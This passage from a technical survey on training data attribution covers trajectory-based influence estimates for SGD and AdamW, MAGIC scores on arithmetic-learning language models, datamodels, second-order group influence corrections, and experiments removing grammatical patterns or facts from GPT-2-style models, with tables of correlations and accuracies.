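Other methods also follow the training run but approximate its derivative to save computation. For plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the estimated effect of leaving an example out of one step starts as the learning rate η times the example's gradient. Each later step multiplies it by I − ηH_t, where H_t is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. In the hand calculation above, this factor was 0.5.

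Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, separate three sources of error in such estimates: mismatches between the formula and the way the model was actually trained, approximations in the formula, and imprecise computer arithmetic. The arithmetic error was small in their experiments. The most important mismatch was that existing methods assumed the optimizer was SGD even when the model had been trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

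The SGD formula fails for AdamW because AdamW's update isn't proportional to the gradient. Leaving an example out also changes AdamW's two running averages, which affect later updates. Deng and colleagues' version tracks the parameters and both averages together, which triples the memory and computation for the main part of the calculation. They tested it by leaving one example out of one step and continuing training. The table gives the rank correlations between the predicted and measured effects at the highest and lowest learning rates they report for each model.

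| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
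| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimizer helped in every case, but the estimates were still poor at a high learning rate. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to linearization. Each step adds some error, more at a higher learning rate, and the errors accumulate until training ends. For examples used in the last few steps, the estimates ranked the effects almost perfectly at all three learning rates they tested on MNIST. Their formula also approximates the Hessian from the examples' gradients, so some of the remaining error comes from that approximation, whereas an exact derivative would leave only linearization error.

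The best MNIST results come from runs that hardly train the network. AdamW typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step, and these runs had fewer than 100 steps. At a learning rate of 0.00001, few parameters can have moved by more than about 0.001.

Deng and colleagues also derive a warning signal that needs no retraining. If u is the predicted shift in the parameters at some step and v is AdamW's average squared gradient for one parameter, the error that the step adds to that parameter is roughly proportional to

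η(‖u‖²/√v + (H_t u)²/v),

where (H_t u) stands for that parameter's entry. Both terms are quadratic in the shift, so an example with twice the predicted effect has about four times the error. On the MNIST networks, this signal had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. It can therefore identify the examples whose estimates deserve the least trust.

For choosing training data, they recommend predicting only a few steps ahead. On MNIST, the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001. A longer horizon includes more of an example's later effects but accumulates more error.

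### A language model that learns arithmetic

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to two language models trained from scratch, with 86 million and 152 million parameters. Half of the training text came from the web and half was synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. On a test of 200 problems of this unseen kind, the smaller model eventually solved 189 and the larger one solved all 200. Each MAGIC score measures the effect of one training block of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) on the loss for these problems.

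The calculation overflowed on the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps. The length of Δ grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step back. A number that starts at 1 and grows by 0.5% per step exceeds the largest value that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold after about 17,800 steps. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were not finite numbers.

The finite scores were not usable either. The largest was 5.5 × 10³⁰, which would mean that removing one block changes the loss by that amount, and no removal could do that. Higher-precision arithmetic would prevent the overflow but not this problem. It is an extreme case of a slope that holds only for a tiny change in weight.

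Lee and colleagues then limited the length of Δ during the backward pass, without changing the training run. All the scores became finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each figure comes from 12 retrained models, so an LDS of 0.2 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. This range rules out near-perfect predictions but is too wide to distinguish weak ones from useless ones. Limiting Δ also makes the scores no longer exact derivatives, so this test doesn't isolate linearization error.

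Making the run smoother could also harm learning. Without a constant inside AdamW's square root, the scores were not finite even for a short stretch of training. A constant of 0.000001 gave an LDS of 0.96 there, but with 0.0001 or more, the model never learned arithmetic and solved none of the 200 problems.

### Short windows

Differentiating a short stretch of training worked much better. Lee and colleagues took a saved checkpoint, continued training for a fixed number of steps and differentiated only those steps. To test the scores, they retrained from the checkpoint without a random 1% of the blocks used in those steps. The scores therefore estimate the effect of removing blocks from those steps only, with everything the model learned before the checkpoint left in place.

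For the larger model, they placed four 100-step windows before, during and after the point where it learned the skill. They retrained 48 times for each window.

| Problems solved at the checkpoint | Median LDS | Typical effect of a removal, relative to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.99 | 0.08% |
| 17 of 200 | 0.86 | 0.22% |
| 89 of 200 | 0.99 | 1.1% |
| 174 of 200 | 0.99 | 1.1% |

The estimates were least accurate when the skill was just appearing. All four windows come from one training run, so it isn't clear whether other runs would show the same pattern. The effects were also small, as expected when a linear estimate is accurate.

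A simpler method multiplies each block's gradient at the checkpoint by the gradient of the test loss, without following the steps in between. Its LDS ranged from −0.08 to 0.21 on six windows where MAGIC scored 0.57 to 0.99. The simple scores did not predict the results of retraining, although they looked plausible because they marked arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful.

With the smaller model, Lee and colleagues varied the length of the window and the number of blocks in each step.

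| Steps in the window | Blocks per step | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 512 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 128 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 256 | −0.08 |

At 256 blocks per step, the predictions became useless somewhere between 100 and 400 steps, even though the fraction of data removed stayed at 1%. Elsewhere in the experiment, the number of steps and blocks per step changed together, so their separate effects are unclear. The number of steps alone can't explain the failure, because the exact derivative of Chen and colleagues' image classifier still gave useful predictions over 2,000 steps. How far the linear prediction holds depends on the training procedure as well as the amount of data removed.

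### Scores that hold for one run only

Lee and colleagues also compared four windows that used identical blocks but differed in batch size, optimizer or the constant in AdamW. The rank correlations between the windows' block scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Between runs with different seeds, the correlations were 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as expected by chance. A block's score can therefore accurately predict the effect of removing it from one run and still be almost unrelated to its effect in another.

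This limits what we can learn from the scores about a newly trained model. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging single-model predictions over seeds gives a prediction for the average model. Suppose the scores from any two runs have a correlation of 0.05 because they share a common average and otherwise vary independently. One run's scores then have a correlation of only about 0.22 with that average. Averaging 20 runs raises this to about 0.72, and 100 runs to about 0.92. If the true correlation between runs is zero, averaging doesn't help.

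Patterns across types of text were more stable. The arithmetic came in four families: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, procedures in words, and code. In the larger model's first window, worked examples were 2.8 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and 2.6 times as common among the most harmful 5%. For single facts, both figures were about 2.1. Web text was rare in both groups. Other runs showed similar patterns. Worked examples and single facts thus had large effects in both directions, but their average scores were small and changed sign between windows.

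### Deleting a whole family

To find out what each whole family contributed, Lee and colleagues continued training the larger model from the checkpoint at which it solved 17 problems. In each run they removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks, enough to remove an entire arithmetic family, and trained on the rest for eight epochs. They used three seeds for each kind of removal.

| Blocks removed | Problems solved afterwards, out of 200 |
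|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Procedures in words | 144 |
| Random blocks | 148 |
| A quarter of the web text | 163 |

Without worked examples, the model could no longer solve even the 17 problems it had solved before. The influence estimate for a family is minus the sum of its scores, and since the average scores were small and changed sign, it would not have consistently predicted this loss. This is possibly because the examples are redundant. Like masked points in least squares, one worked example may matter little while thousands of similar ones remain, even if the skill depends on having some of them.

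The order of the four arithmetic families matches how often each appeared among the most helpful blocks in the corresponding window. With only four families, a perfect match would occur by chance 1 time in 24. The families also have the same order among the most harmful blocks, so the match shows which families the model is sensitive to, but not whether removing them helps or hurts.

The deletions differ from the windows in size, but they also last for eight epochs, and their effect is measured in correct answers rather than loss. Removing web text raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57%, which may explain the improvement. Worked examples are the only family in the same format as the test, so deleting them takes away practice with the format as well as with arithmetic. Single facts have neither that format nor several operations in a row, yet the model solved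 22 fewer problems after they were deleted than after random removal.

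## Removing many examples together from a neural network's training data

Suppose a language model answers a question correctly as long as its training data contain at least one of three documents that state the answer. Removing one or two of these documents changes nothing, but removing all three makes the answer wrong. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, removing each document on its own has an effect of 0, while removing all three together has an effect of −1. Adding up the individual effects therefore does not predict the effect of removing the group.

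The same masking occurs in least squares, but a neural network has no exact formula for the effect of removing a group. Linearization error does not cause the masking here, because the effects of removing each example alone are exact.

### Fitting a line to retrained models

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, replace the derivative with a regression. For a given test example and training procedure, a datamodel is a function that predicts a trained model's output from the list of examples it was trained on. To build a linear datamodel, a researcher retrains on many random subsets, records the output each time, and fits one coefficient per training example. Ilyas and colleagues show that these linear functions can successfully predict the outputs of deep networks, even though training a deep network is far from a linear process. They also use datamodels to predict the effects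 of other changes to the data and to detect overlap between training and test sets.

The slope for an example is the average difference its presence makes across the random subsets. In the three-document case, suppose each subset keeps each document with probability p. The output is always 1 when document A is present. When A is absent, the output is 0 only if the other two are also absent, which has probability (1 − p)². The slope for A is therefore (1 − p)², which depends on how much data the subsets keep.

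| Share of data kept | Slope per document | Predicted effect of removing one | Predicted effect of removing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 90% | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| True effect from the full data | | 0 | −1 |

When each subset keeps half the data, A is fairly often the only one of the three present, so it gets substantial credit. When each subset keeps 90%, the other two are both missing in only 1 subset in 100, so A gets little credit. Keeping about 42% would make each slope one third and the prediction for removing the whole group exactly right, but the predictions for single removals would be badly wrong.

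A line can also fit nearly all the subsets and still wrongly predict the effect of removing the group of interest. When the random subsets keep 90% of the training data, the fitted line is within 0.02 of the true output for 999 subsets in 1,000. In the remaining one, all three documents are missing, and the line predicts 0.97 when the true output is 0.

As the share of training examples kept approaches 100%, the slope approaches the effect of removing one example from the full data. Each example is either present or absent in these runs, so estimating the slope doesn't require extrapolating from a tiny change in weight. The remaining error arises because the effect of removing many examples together differs from the sum of their individual effects.

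Smaller subsets also make the slopes easier to measure. Suppose noise between training runs gives the output a standard deviation of 0.5. With 10,000 retrained models, the standard error of a slope is about 0.01 at 50% and 0.017 at 90%. The slope of 0.25 is easy to detect, but the slope of 0.01 is smaller than its standard error. However, models trained on half the data may behave differently from the model of interest, and a slope measured at 50% overstates what one redundant document contributes to the full data set.

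The main obstacle is the computation needed to retrain networks. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and ordinary least squares needs at least 50,000 retrained networks to determine a slope for each image. Fewer are enough if one assumes that most slopes are close to zero. One can then use the same networks to fit a separate linear model for each test example.

### Two second-order corrections

Another way to account for groups is to keep the single trained model and add the next term of the Taylor series. That term has the same three sources of curvature as before, and two published corrections include different ones.

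| Source of curvature | *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions* | *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions* |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature lost with the group | Kept | Dropped |
| Change in curvature as the parameters move | Dropped | Dropped |
| Curvature of the measured quantity | Dropped | Kept |

*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* expands the path of the parameters. As the group's weight falls, the weights of the remaining examples rise so that the total stays the same. For a removal fraction α, let

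v = H⁻¹g(S) / (1 − α).

This first-order shift already contains the factor n/(n − k) that corrects the mean of ten numbers. If third derivatives of the loss are small enough to ignore, the second-order estimate of the shift after removal is

v + (H⁻¹H(S) − αI)v / (1 − α).

The bracketed term measures how much the group's share of the curvature differs from its share of the data. It is zero when the group's average Hessian matches that of the whole data set. If the group's share of the curvature in some direction exceeds its share of the data, the correction increases the shift in that direction.

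In a logistic regression on MNIST with half the training images removed, the second-order correction raised the correlation with retraining results by more than 55% compared with summed first-order influence. It also improved the correlation for random groups of various sizes in an artificial data set of 10,000 examples. On deep networks, however, neither first-order nor second-order estimates worked well across different groups.

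*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* leaves the estimated shift as it is and expands f instead. If the parameters shift by δ, then

f(θ̂ + δ) − f(θ̂) ≈ ∇fᵀδ + ½ δᵀ(∇²f)δ.

The influence estimate of the shift is a sum over the group, δ = Σuᵢ, where uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ. Substituting this sum gives

Σᵢ ∇fᵀuᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢᵀ(∇²f)uⱼ.

The first part is the ordinary influence estimate. The second has a term for every pair of examples in the group, including each example paired with itself. For k identical examples, the first part grows in proportion to k and the second in proportion to k².

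For a two-class logistic regression, uᵢ equals rᵢH⁻¹xᵢ. Here rᵢ is the predicted probability of the label +1, minus 1 if the example has that label and minus 0 if it doesn't. The term for a pair is then

rᵢrⱼ · xᵢᵀH⁻¹(∇²f)H⁻¹xⱼ.

If two examples of the same class have inputs that are similar in this sense, the term is positive, because their r values have the same sign. Removing both then raises the test loss by more than the sum of their influences, or lowers it by less. The term is negative for similar inputs from different classes. The same factorization holds for deep classifiers, with the derivatives of the network's outputs in place of the inputs.

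The one-coefficient logistic regression used earlier shows what each correction does. It has 50 training examples of each class, and we measure its loss on a test example with label +1 and input 4.

| Label of the 25 removed | Influence estimate | With lost curvature | With curvature of f | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1.00 | +1.33 | +1.50 | +2.14 |
| −1 | −1.00 | −1.33 | −0.50 | −0.63 |

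Both corrections improve the estimate when removal raises the loss. But if removal lowers the loss, correcting only for the lost curvature makes the estimate worse, because the linear estimate already overstates the decrease.

If f is a regression coefficient or the prediction of a linear model, ∇²f is zero and the pairwise term disappears. In the least squares example with two masked points at x = 3, removing both changes the slope by −0.9. The summed influence is −0.09, with or without the pairwise term. Correcting for lost curvature gives −0.32, about a third of the actual change. The pairwise term measures whether two examples push the test loss in related ways, not whether one example would matter more if the other were gone.

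Neither correction can solve the three-document problem. A second-order estimate includes only single effects and interactions between pairs. Removing any two of the documents changes nothing, and the loss appears only when all three are removed.

Tailor and colleagues avoid this expansion by scoring the whole group at once. They approximate the network by a Gaussian process, a regression model that also gives the uncertainty of each prediction, and calculate how much that uncertainty would grow without the group. For example, with three identical observations of a quantity whose prior variance is ten times the noise variance, removing one increases the uncertainty by 0.19 nats, a unit of information. Removing all three increases it by 1.72 nats, nearly three times the sum of the three individual increases. But the calculation must account for the rest of the training data for every candidate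 group.

### Tests of the pairwise term

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* compares these estimates with retraining on six combinations of model and data: logistic regression and a multilayer perceptron on MNIST, multilayer perceptrons on FashionMNIST and two regression data sets, and a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. To make the groups' effects hard to predict, the researchers built each group from a random training example and the examples for which the model gave the most similar outputs. Each group had 400 members, or 100 for the small Concrete regression data set. For each combination, they retrained from scratch without each of 50 groups in turn and measured the change in average loss on held-out data.

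Summed influence ranked the groups well in some MNIST tests, but on the harder combinations its rank correlation with retraining was close to zero. Adding the pairwise term gave the highest correlation in all six cases, with a gain of up to 0.67. The correction for lost curvature was unstable. Adding it to the pairwise estimate either barely changed the correlation or lowered it substantially. The researchers explain that the held-out loss is a smooth function of a network's parameters, but the trained parameters need not change smoothly with the example weights, so their second derivative with respect to those weights can be unreliable.

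The choice of measured quantity probably helped as well. Training brings the loss on the training data close to a minimum, and the average loss on similar held-out data is then often near its minimum too. The gradient is small near a minimum, so the linear term is small and the quadratic term matters more. Cook's distance is the extreme case, where the gradient is exactly zero. The gain from the quadratic term could be much smaller for the prediction on a single test input. The groups were also small, at less than 1% of the training data for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

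The researchers then used the pairwise term to choose training data. When examples are added instead of removed, the linear term changes sign but the quadratic term doesn't, so the estimate rewards useful examples and penalizes ones that resemble those already chosen. The researchers selected examples greedily, adding the best remaining one at each step. Small networks trained on the MNIST and FashionMNIST images chosen this way had a lower test loss than ones trained on random images, and the chosen images were spread across the classes about as evenly as random ones.

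At a larger scale, they chose 13,534 of about 270,000 instruction examples for each of seven tasks and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the average score over five seeds.

| Task | Random choice | Summed influence | With pairwise term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 46.8 | 19.4 | 52.7 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 24.7 | 20.6 | 30.9 |
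| ARC-Easy (science) | 90.0 | 88.7 | 90.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 56.5 | 48.7 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (common sense) | 77.5 | 77.4 | 79.4 |
| ECQA (common sense) | 69.9 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| Average | 63.0 | 57.3 | 66.9 |

Choosing examples by summed influence was worse than choosing at random on six tasks, and adding the pairwise term made it better than random on all six. Both methods took about 31 GPU-hours in total, because the greedy step takes only about 50 seconds per task. On GSM8K and ECQA, methods that select text similar to the task did better still.

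These scores are evidence that redundancy matters, but not that the estimates match the effects of retraining. The researchers computed the estimates on a model fine-tuned on a random 5% of the pool. They then trained the original model on only the chosen examples, which is a much larger change than adding a few examples to an existing training set.

### Removing a grammatical pattern or a set of facts

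A group can also consist of all the text with particular content. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style language models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained a second model on the same data without the sentences containing that pattern. They then checked whether influence scores from the first model pointed to the removed sentences.

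The tests are pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. For pairs that only the first model passed, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the training sentences by how much more they influenced the grammatical sentence than the ungrammatical one. They ranked only a sample of five million sentences to save computation. The table shows the results for 5.6 billion tokens.

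| Pattern | Accuracy with all text | Accuracy without the pattern | Top ten sentences that contain the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few …" but not "There are all …" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative or similar context | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |

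The last column uses K-FAC, a simpler version of the EK-FAC approximation to the inverse curvature. K-FAC found the missing sentences more often than the two other influence methods tested, one of which did not use curvature. For reflexives, though, a keyword search called BM25 did better than all three influence methods, and all of its top ten sentences contained the pattern.

Many of the other highly ranked sentences were relevant too. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it can still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Removing every sentence with a reflexive therefore still leaves sentences the model could learn the pattern from.

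The filters also missed some sentences. In a manual check of 100 candidates per pattern, the filter caught 78% of the true cases for "there are few" and 62% for "which girls ran". Incomplete removal matters most when examples are redundant. If a filter finds only two of the three documents in the opening example, the model can still learn the answer from the third, and the group appears to have no effect. Missed sentences may partly explain why accuracy on "there are few" fell by only seven points.

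Sindlinger and colleagues considered facts that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, if the two appeared together in at least ten training sentences. They counted a fact as known only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different phrasings. For all the facts that a model knew, they removed the sentences mentioning both entities, along with sentences mentioning just one if that entity was not too common. They then retrained once without any of these sentences, which made up 1.2% of the sentences in a Wikipedia corpus and 0.6% in a corpus of openly licensed text.

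Before the removal, the Wikipedia model got 659 of the 3,221 facts right. The new model got 261 of those wrong but 158 others right, so overall accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. In the other corpus, it fell from 18.8% to 15.1%. Some gains came from removing competing answers. For example, without the sentences about Warsaw, the model no longer ranked it above Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Removing the evidence for one fact can thus improve the answer to another, and scoring only each fact's own sentences would miss this effect.

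The influence rankings were less reliable for the removed facts than for the grammatical patterns. Sentences mentioning both entities made up at most 35% of the top ten in the openly licensed corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one entity. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23", which ranked highly partly because the scoring method gives a single name more weight in a short text.

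Part of the measured removal effect is also noise. Each comparison uses two models that start with the same parameters but see the training sentences in a different order. In the reflexive test at 5.6 billion tokens, 354 test pairs went from right to wrong after the removal and 103 went from wrong to right. At 68 million tokens, 276 went from right to wrong and 312 went the other way, so accuracy rose. Sindlinger and colleagues treat the pairs that went from right to wrong as the ones that depended on the removed text, though some of them probably changed only because the sentence order did.

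The retraining shows that some of these groups matter, and the rankings show that individual scores often point to the right kind of text. Neither tests an estimate of a group's removal effect. Such a test would add up the influence estimates of the removed sentences and compare the total with the change after retraining, preferably for many groups and several seeds. The scores in this study can't be used for this because Sindlinger and colleagues scaled every gradient to the same length before comparing directions. The ranking results don't track the removal effects either, since "there are few" had the highest share of correct sentences in the top ten and the smallest fall in accuracy.

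Scaling gradients makes it possible to find redundant text whose individual effects are tiny. If a model has learned an answer from three similar documents, the gradient of each may be almost zero but still point in the same direction as the question's gradient. After scaling, all three can rank at the top, even though removing any one of them would change almost nothing.
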